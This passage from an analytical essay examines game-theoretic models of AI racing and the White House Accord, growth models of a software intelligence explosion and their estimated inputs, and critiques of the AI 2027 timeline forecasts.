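- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
- If C is above 8.9, each state does better by pausing even if the other races.

A state that regards losing control as ten times as bad as winning is good would therefore pause unilaterally.

Tan's players decide whether to deploy an AI of value V. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster in which each player loses D. Deployment costs I. If the loser of the race gets none of V, the player who deploys first can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other can expect −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both, so deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I. If V = 6, π = 0.5, D = 10 and I = 1, deploying first gives −3 and losing the race gives −5. If D were 1,000,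 the payoffs would be −498 and −500, and the difference would still be 2. Tan calls the range in which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

The comparison leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys, which would give both of them 0, better than either −3 or −5. Tan omits it because the model describes a race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given. The two papers therefore differ in whether a player can reduce the chance of disaster by holding back. A player can do so in Roussel and colleagues' model, where the danger depends on the winner's own choice, but not in Tan's, where someone will deploy anyway and the danger is the same whoever does. If Tan's players could also wait together, each player in the example would have reason to wait as long as it expected the other to. This is the same problem of trust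 that Roussel and colleagues find at intermediate values of C.

The cancellation also fails within Tan's own model if the players are not equally safe. If the rival's AI would be safe with probability 0.8, following would give −2, which is better than −3, and a larger D would strengthen the case for following. Tan discusses the opposite case, in which a player who believes its own AI is safer has more reason to race as D grows.

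Roussel and colleagues make restraint look too easy in a different way. They assume that one state still wins when both pause, and that the winner's superintelligence is certain to be safe. Their model also leaves out the delay, the risk and the possibility of secret cheating that a real moratorium would involve.

Neither extreme fits a world in which rivals watch each other and restraint is conditional. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for this and finds that racing, restraint or both can be equilibria, depending on the hazard. *The IAEA Solution* describes another way to avoid a race, a self-enforcing pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leadership are high, the pact's success depends on the gap between the rivals. The conclusion that racing is the only rational choice therefore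 assumes that players expect their rivals to race regardless, and anyone who uses it in a policy argument needs evidence for that expectation.

### From the model to the White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They committed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee. The Accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't mention the speed of development.

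Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race in the model. Labs remain free to choose their research share, so they face the same 8.25% hurdle and still choose 50%. Audits might lead them to do more safety research, but even a safety share of 25% leaves the probability of catastrophe at 54%, compared with 4% for the same share under a common rule. Adding a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't help, because each lab would gain by breaking it. If one lab kept to the common-rule pace, the others would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%.

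The first step of this argument doesn't depend on the calibration. An agreement that doesn't change the labs' payoffs can't change their choices, whatever the values of κ, r and the prize. But readers can't learn much about the Accord from this result, because Gan assumes that the Accord has no effect on the incentive to go fast, and the conclusion follows from that assumption.

The calibration affects whether labs race faster when audits improve safety research. Gan reports that they do, but this holds only if safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes. In Gan's sensitivity analysis, racing labs put 95% of their compute into capabilities research when safety research is a quarter less productive than in the baseline, compared with 50% in the baseline. So if safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, audits that improved it could slow the race. By Gan's formula for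 safety learning, raising the safety share from 5% to about 14% would make up for the lower productivity. Gan's claim that better safety research speeds up the race therefore depends on a guess, because Gan chose the baseline productivity to match another judgment from the AI Futures Project's example, that strict regulation would cut the probability of catastrophe to about 40%.

The claim that a pledge wouldn't hold depends on the structure of the model. In Gan's model, each lab chooses its research share once, so no lab can respond when another breaks its pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs can respond, and restraint without a binding rule is an equilibrium if the hazard is high enough. Audits could help sustain that restraint by showing each company what the others are building. The Accord may not do this, because it doesn't require companies to publish audit results. But its signatories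 will meet regularly, and a small change to the auditors' duties could make a difference that Gan's model can't represent.

Gan gives a good reason not to count on the Accord to slow development, since nothing in its text is meant to do that. The 54% and 57% figures should carry much less weight, because they depend on the 75% and the 18 months, which come from a scenario.

### Does agreement among models count as support?

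Several of these models imply that a bigger advantage for the winner makes a race more dangerous, but they are not independent evidence for that conclusion. Bova and colleagues reused the 2013 model's equilibrium and its uniform distribution of capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues kept the uniform distribution and the fixed trade-off between safety and performance. Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be harder with more players or better information about relative capability, but they base both expectations on the 2013 model, so these are not further evidence for it.

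As with the versions of the epidemic model, agreement among race models can't test an assumption they all share. Suppose there is a 70% chance that skimping on safety gives AI developers a decisive gain in speed, and that a conclusion has an 80% chance of being right if this assumption is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The conclusion's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 65%. Agreement among many models that share the assumption might raise the 80% to 100%, which would bring the overall probability to 79%. More models of the same kind can't raise it further, but it could rise with evidence that safety work slows companies down.

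A model that drops an assumption the others share tests a conclusion better than one that keeps it. By that standard, the claim that rivalry raises risk is the most robust. It holds in models with chance, with learning over time and with several labs, and the known exception requires rivals who can see and match each other's moves. Fewer models support the claim that more competitors make things worse, and it also has exceptions. Safety research usually helps but can backfire. Whether information helps or hurts depends on the model, as does whether a self-interested player should race.

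| Model | Main change from the 2013 model | Direction of result |
|---|---|---|
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Luck helps decide the winner | Public information is safer than private, unless small leads are highly decisive |
| Stafford and colleagues | States can wait and learn before deploying | Enmity never lowers risk; safer technology can raise it |
| Roussel and colleagues | States pause or race, and disaster can be far worse than losing | Pausing can be rational |
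| Tan | A rival will deploy anyway, and is equally safe | Racing is rational however bad the disaster |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Firms see and answer each other's moves | Restraint can last if the hazard is high enough; hidden capabilities can undermine it |
| Gan | Labs choose a research share, and a head start only improves their odds | Rivalry raises risk; full publication removes the incentive to race |

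## What makes growth models predict an explosion, and how well are their inputs known?

The 18-month takeoff in Gan's race model came from a scenario. Researchers use growth models to try to derive such figures from how research works. The models explore whether AI that does AI research would make progress ever faster, or whether new ideas would become so hard to find that progress slowed anyway. In a growth explosion, the growth rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Most recent models concern a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems produce such growth by improving their own software on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

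### The core equation

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how much useful work it gets out of a chip, and let E be research effort, counted in researchers. Leaving out a constant, the standard equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent λ describes the returns to adding researchers. If it is below 1, doubling their number less than doubles the pace of progress, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of E^λ/A^β, which rises with effort and falls as software improves.

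The economist Charles Jones introduced this form in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that in Jones's model, a fixed number of researchers can't sustain even exponential growth, and steady growth requires a growing population. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones later modeled production as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over. They emphasized full automation as the condition for explosive growth, because essential tasks that improve slowly hold back everything else.

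Full automation of AI research closes the loop. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate then becomes

c × A^(λ−β),

where c is a constant. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller.

Suppose software quality is growing threefold a year when the loop closes. The equation then gives these totals:

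| λ − β | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 4.2-fold | 146-fold | Infinite after 2.3 years |
| 0 | 3-fold | 9-fold | 59,049-fold |
| −0.1 | 2.8-fold | 7.3-fold | about 1,700-fold |

In the top row, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 6.6 months, the second 5.1 and the third 3.9, and infinitely many doublings would take a total of 28 months.

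In the bottom row, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and growth slows to 1.7-fold a year by the end of the decade. Software is still about 1,700 times better by then, so a model without an explosion can predict enormous change. The two lower rows are hard to tell apart early on. They differ by about 6% after one year, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide, but by 36-fold after ten.

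### What an infinite output means

No software can be infinitely good, so the model must stop applying before the date on which A becomes infinite. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes otherwise. Defenders of these models expect the curve to fit only part of the process, as an exponential curve fits the early growth of a population that later levels off. Something the model leaves out must determine the software's progress after that part ends, but the equation doesn't show what that will be or how good the software will be when it happens.

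Ord's main candidate is the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. If every generation of AI needs some minimum time to produce the next, only a finite number of generations can fit before any given date, so A stays finite however large each improvement is. In the example with λ − β = 0.39, the fourth doubling takes about three months and the 21st takes less than a day. Large training runs can currently take three months or more. Once software has improved eightfold, developers could therefore match the equation's pace at current training times only if they can find the later improvements without training a new model from scratch.

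The infinity also depends on the assumption that every doubling raises the growth rate by the same percentage. Ord shows that growth can overtake every exponential curve and still never become infinite, for example when the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A. Suppose each doubling adds 31% of the *original* growth rate, instead of 31% of the current one. The first doubling has the same effect in both versions, but progress now takes 4.7 years to become ten times faster, compared with 2.1 years in the standard version, and A never becomes infinite. Economists have tested such models mostly on growth of a few percent a year, so the choice between these curves is a structural assumption with little evidence behind it.

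### How λ and β are estimated

Researchers estimate these exponents from a period when humans did nearly all the research. If the growth rate E^λ/A^β is steady, λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio r = λ/β is therefore the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort, or the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. An explosion requires r above 1.

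*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several estimates of the ratio. One comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), which uses computer vision data. Two come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), and a 2024 estimate by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho is for computer chess.

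| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, which leaves out unpublished work and advances borrowed from neighboring fields. They call the data and assumptions in this debate "shakier than most people realize".

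The most prominent use of these estimates is in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39, as in the worked example. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months, so that a year's worth of today's progress would take five weeks. By the same arithmetic, A would become infinite about two months later, so the tenfold figure comes from close to the point where the model has to fail.

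A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, whereas Jones's theory, as both Ord and Tadepalli present it, requires λ to be at most 1. The implication becomes absurd when the number of researchers jumps. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. With λ = 1.40, a thousandfold increase in effort would speed up progress about 16,000-fold overnight. Chan and colleagues avoid this by starting their calculation from today's pace, and they acknowledge that the equation may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labor.

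Steady historical growth can be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to β, which determines whether growth accelerates but not how quickly. If r is in fact 1.39 but λ is 1, then β is 0.72, λ − β is 0.28, and the worked example reaches infinity in 3.3 years instead of 2.3.

Errors in r itself matter more, because they can change the sign. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly during the years the data cover. Some advances that look like better software, including the transformer architecture behind today's language models, bring large gains only in big training runs. If the number of chips stopped growing, such gains might be harder to find, and r would be lower than the historical figure. Other omissions make the estimate too low. Most studies ignore improvements made after the initial training, and they treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of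 weaker ones, although no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace a brilliant one. Nobody knows how these biases balance out, and the central estimates are close enough to 1 that the biases could determine whether r is above or below it.

### Compute bottlenecks

The core equation assumes that research needs only researchers, but AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. A common way to include both is

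R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where R is the pace of research, L is labor and C is computing power for experiments, with each set to 1 today. If ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. As labor grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and R can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ).

With ρ = −0.2, unlimited AI labor makes research at most 32 times faster, which matches the roughly 30-fold limit in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* The limit is very sensitive to ρ, rising to about 1,000-fold at −0.1 and falling to fourfold at −0.5. The same post quotes the research group Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of ρ for AI research. With such a bottleneck, progress could accelerate at first. Once extra labor stopped helping, growth would slow whatever the value of λ, because ideas would keep getting harder to find and nothing would compensate.

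In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought replies that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient too, so a fixed stock of chips could run ever more of them. This works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a constant size, but not if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Efficiency gains would then enlarge both by the same factor, and the chips could run no more experiments than before. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data suggest an explosion is impossible in that case, and that nobody yet knows whether experiments do have to grow this way. Researchers can sometimes predict how a large model will behave from very small ones, which is a reason to doubt that they always must.

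### Partial automation, efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's paper, published in October 2026, drops the assumption of full automation. It treats AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which AI can do while humans do the rest. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per chip on those tasks.

Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks. If research needs every task in a fixed proportion, even unlimited AI labor makes it at most ten times faster, once all the humans move to the remaining tenth. If extra work on one task can partly make up for a shortage on another, the limit is higher, about 370-fold at Tadepalli's baseline. This limit rises as AI learns to do more tasks.

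An explosion in this model requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit research. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labor has to cover more tasks. The condition resembles the one for r. Each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both efficiency and the limit that the human tasks place on research.

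Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. The return is the ratio of these rates on a logarithmic scale, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, which is barely above the threshold of 1.

Capability passes comfortably, with a return of 3.45, but the calculation has more steps. Tadepalli starts from the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. The evaluation group METR found that this horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software, and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to humans. The 60% comes from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite, which were chosen for testing AI and may not resemble the work of an AI laboratory. Even the lowest value Tadepalli considers for this input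 gives a capability return of about 1.4 if the other inputs stay the same.

Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of draws, and in another 37% only efficiency fell short. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

The sensitivity analysis is more informative. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Tadepalli's baseline pools four estimates of that rate. The highest, based on the falling price of running open models, is 3.2-fold a year and would give a return of 1.36. The lowest, which counts only gains that don't depend on the size of the training run, is about 1.09-fold a year and would give a return of 0.10.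 Choosing a different estimate of this one input can therefore change the prediction from an explosion to almost no feedback.

This also limits how a regulator could use the model. Tadepalli calculates that lowering the efficiency return by about 6% would rule out an explosion at the baseline. That is the distance from 1.07 to 1, but the 95% range for the return is 0.45 to 2.52. The model also leaves out experimental computing power, which might prevent an explosion, and AI with better research judgment than any human, which might cause one. Such AI features prominently in the *AI 2027* forecast.

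### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the stronger claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that such rapid growth would follow.

One objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad's evidence includes Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the industry maintained that pace while research productivity fell 18-fold, so research effort must have risen about 18-fold. Even with that decline, feedback wouldn't necessarily fizzle out. Hardware capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which makes r about 5. That figure is somewhat inflated, because it counts spending on equipment as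 well as labor, and improving chips also requires new factories. Still, the growth equation already includes diminishing returns as β, so a skeptic has to show that they outweigh λ.

Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can stop the process. If a tenth of an algorithm's running time can't be sped up, the algorithm can never run more than ten times faster. This is the strongest of the objections, and it uses the same arithmetic as the 90% automation example. The best reply is that the slow part may keep shrinking. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but add that nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate. Thorstad separately discusses physical limits, which guarantee that growth will end eventually but not that it will end soon.

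Another objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. How small these gains look depends on the scale, since a fixed gain in chess rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor. But the growth models do have a gap here. Ord observes that when A measures efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI workers grows but their ability stays the same. Explaining how they would produce something far more intelligent than themselves requires a separate argument.

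Thorstad's most general point is that claims of such extraordinary growth require extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth so often levels off. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in finite time, to world population, and it gave an infinite population by 2026. Population growth had sped up for centuries, but then families became smaller, which the curve had no variable for. The example is a good reason to distrust any predicted date for infinity, but it is weaker evidence against a temporary acceleration, which did occur. Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up requires about 8.5 doublings, or software about 360 times as efficient, and growth could level off after that without contradicting them.

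### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching explosion in national statistics. In his model, the economy uses labor and information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, the standard measure of how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production and growth accelerates without limit. If it is below 1, labor remains the bottleneck and better computers eventually stop mattering. With an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital improving by 10% a year, growth takes off after about 70 years.

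Nordhaus applied six tests to American data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2015. Four of the tests were negative or ambiguous. Productivity growth, for example, had peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1% a year from 2000 to 2014. The other two were weakly positive, because capital was receiving a rising share of income and information capital was becoming a larger share of all capital. Nordhaus extended these two trends and found that they would take roughly a century to reach the levels at which growth takes off in the model. The published article (Nordhaus 2021) also concluded that the singularity was not near.

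Critics in a forum thread on the paper replied that past economic data couldn't reveal a process that starts only when AI crosses a threshold. This is largely right for a software explosion, which would begin inside a few companies whose research is a tiny part of national output. Nordhaus's model also doesn't include λ or β. The extrapolation partly assumes its conclusion, because it extends slow trends in a straight line to test a theory that predicts they will bend. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepted the tests as some evidence against an imminent explosion but thought they relied on a small amount of short-term data and a model with very strong built-in assumptions.

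The tests are still relevant to what would happen after an explosion in AI software. The economy would continue to need materials, energy and physical work, and Nordhaus's model shows why output might not grow explosively too. If the critics are right that economic statistics can't be evidence against a software explosion, its proponents need to look for evidence inside the AI companies.

### Is the feedback visible in 2026?

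AI does more of the work than it used to. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By August 2026, AI was carrying out 26% of the company's research and development work with people giving only broad direction, up from 1% in March. These figures measure how far automation has gone, whereas the growth equation takes automation as its starting point and λ − β describes what happens next. That difference could be negative even if a company automated everything.

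Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and an internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. This is evidence that AI can write most of the code without greatly accelerating progress. We can infer little about λ − β from it, because AI is still far from improving itself without humans. Either AI has added little to total research effort so far, or it has added a good deal but harder problems have offset the gain.

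In late November the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported. The two statements are compatible, because laboratories have long needed increasing research effort to keep progress steady, and AI may now supply much of the increase. His remark doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips and staff, so it can't help estimate either exponent.

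The clearest sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, which the company published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a newly trained model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

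The record doesn't show how much of the change at OpenAI came from AI doing research. More computing power, better data or a single good idea from a human could all lower the loss. The size of the jump is another reason for caution about crediting AI research. With λ − β = 0.39, the growth rate becomes seven times higher only after software has improved almost 150-fold. Loss isn't the same quantity as A, so the comparison is rough, but the feedback in the equation builds up gradually and would not normally appear as a sudden break in the trend. To estimate λ − β, researchers would need to know whether progress keeps speeding up with each doubling of software quality while the number of chips and human researchers stays the same. They can't observe that at companies that are adding both as fast as they can.

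## What goes wrong when a simple model is made to give a date?

Growth models describe what happens after AI takes over AI research, but they leave open when that will be. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read attempt to supply the date, is a month-by-month story in which a leading company fully automates its coding early in 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of the year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the story alongside a model to estimate when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2030.

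### From a time horizon to a date

The model starts from the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and measures mostly on software tasks. The usual figure is the 50% horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter, because AI systems fail more often on longer tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR (2026) found about the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, after revising its tasks.

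The simpler of the group's two timelines models extends the 80% horizon until it reaches the level at which a forecaster thinks an AI would be a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic set this threshold at tasks that take a person 1.5 months, and Lifland set it at 10 years. The model starts at 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months. It assigns roughly 40 to 45% probability each to an exponential curve, on which the doubling time stays constant, and a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

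The model then adds a speed-up from AI assistance, which makes software research 1.1 times as fast at the start and, with Lifland's inputs, 8.5 times as fast by the time a superhuman coder arrives. The program averages this factor with 1 for computing power, which AI assistance doesn't increase. The speed-up makes even the "exponential" curve bend upward when plotted against calendar time.

### Infinity in 45 months

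In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. Its main target was the superexponential curve. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6, so n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

This total stays below 45 months however large n is, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. A curve that starts in April 2025 therefore reaches an infinite time horizon by January 2029. In general, if the first doubling takes T months and each one takes a fraction α less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after T/α months, regardless of the starting horizon or the threshold.

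The table gives the number of months each curve needs, before any speed-up from AI research, counting a month of work as 167 hours.

| Starting 80% horizon | Threshold | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 44.9 | 29.3 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73.3 | 36.9 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206.0 | 44.6 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234.4 | 44.8 |

Jurkovic's and Lifland's estimates of the threshold differed by a factor of 80, but on the superexponential curve this changes the arrival date by less than eight months. A Reddit user made a more extreme change to the group's own program, cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035 because the simulation also includes slower curves.

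The forecasters have a good answer to the nanosecond test, which lowered the starting horizon but kept the first doubling time fixed. They think the doubling time depends on how capable AI is, so a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling. By that rule, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its next doubling and about 163 years to reach an infinite horizon.

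That answer doesn't make the date any better founded, because the date still depends almost entirely on T and α. The model's 80% range for T, 2.5 to 9 months, puts infinity 25 to 90 months away. Changing α to 5% would put it 90 months away, and changing it to 15% would put it 30 months away, but the original model fixed α at 10% with little justification. Its simulations varied many other inputs, so the spread of dates looked like a full account of the uncertainty even though it left out uncertainty about α, one of the inputs that mattered most.

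### Curves that fit the same points

METR had 11 data points at the time. To show how little these constrain a forecast, titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. One is the superexponential curve, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and an α of 8.4%. The other also accelerates, but gradually, and never becomes infinite. Both fit the past data about equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second gives a horizon of a few months.

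Running a model backwards is another way to test it. When titotal did this, the model implied that AI research in early 2025 was going about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made it only 3 to 30% faster. For earlier years the speed-up factor fell below 1, which would mean that AI assistance had slowed researchers down. The superexponential curve also did not fit the time horizons of older AI systems.

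The AI 2027 website illustrated the forecast with a rising curve that the model hadn't produced. Its caption said each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. That difference would make the curve reach infinity in 30 months instead of 45. The graph also left out the two oldest AI systems and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, another co-author, later plotted new AI systems on versions of this graph and presented them as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to tell.

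The group preferred its second, more complicated model, which starts from the date when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. The write-up fits an S-shaped curve to past scores to estimate that date. But titotal read the program and found that it never uses the curve, and that each forecaster had instead entered a range of dates by hand. Lifland replied that the fit had informed those ranges, but they differed from it considerably.

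### What the authors conceded and disputed

The authors replied briefly in June 2025 and at length late that year. They paid titotal $500 under a bounty program for finding errors, and paid another critic, Peter Johnson, the same amount. They agreed that their explanation of the superexponential curve was underdeveloped, that the RE-Bench step served little purpose, and that the graph should have come from the model. They also found another bug in the graph's code. They thought titotal had exaggerated the harm, because the model's typical path rose more slowly than the graph during 2025, so new results would have looked like stronger support if they had plotted that path.

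The poor backcast came mostly from a bug. The program calculated the speed-up halfway to the superhuman coder as the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the mean only to the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median nine months later and removed the impossible values in the past. It also made the superexponential curve fit the old horizons much better and the exponential curve fit them worse. The authors said the good fit was partly luck, since they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it.

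After the forecasters made the corrections that the two critics prompted, and a few of their own, Lifland's median in the simpler model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. They stressed that 30% is still a serious possibility, and a bug doesn't show that an early date is wrong. But since the median shifted by more than two years when other people checked the work, the original date shouldn't have changed anyone's beliefs much.

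The authors still defended the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more weight. They argued that time horizons are defined relative to people, so if an AI is better than people at coding tasks of every length, there may be no length at which its success rate drops below 80%, which would make its horizon infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the real curve must bend upward at some point. They added that very long tasks mostly require general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings should be easier. In their original write-up, they had been less sure that the horizon would become infinite. METR grades AI on its absolute success rate, and people also fail more often on longer tasks, so they noted that it might never happen.

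The argument from infinite horizons is sound if the AI's success rate stays above 80% at every length. Even then, it shows only that the curve bends somewhere. The model's early dates come from assuming that the curve is already bending at 15 minutes, which is the least supported part of the model. Lifland's own intuition, recorded in the reply, was that the bend becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and that the formula was too aggressive at short ones.

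### The dates move out and back

At the end of December 2025 the group replaced both models with a single one, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It divides progress into three stages. AI first automates coding, then "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), and finally improves itself once human researchers are obsolete. METR's trend still determines how much effective compute the first stage requires. The new model also accounts for the chips needed for experiments, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and slower growth in computing power and staff.

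With median inputs, the new model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in December 2031. The old model had given January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. A smaller speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder accounted for about two years of the five-year difference from the superexponential date. Revised parameters, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for experimental chips each added about a year. The group said these changes to the model had shifted its views more than new data about AI had.

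The new model's added detail corrected some real omissions, but its dates still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. Switching from superexponential to exponential growth delayed Kokotajlo's date for an "automated coder" by five years, to 2034. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its whole staff of human software engineers, which is a slightly lower bar than a superhuman coder. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and reports that changing one of them, which sets whether doublings get easier, can move the automated coder's date from 2028 to 2049.

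During 2026 the dates came forward again. The table shows the forecasters' own medians, after they had adjusted the model's output by judgment.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

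The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change partly to METR's newer data. Kokotajlo shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon required of an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. That may have been sensible, but it means the required horizon was a guess that could change along with the data.

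In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. A simple model of uplift assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028. If current uplift were only 1.2, reaching 20 would take 33 months. This model can't produce an infinity, and a skeptic can easily see which number to dispute.

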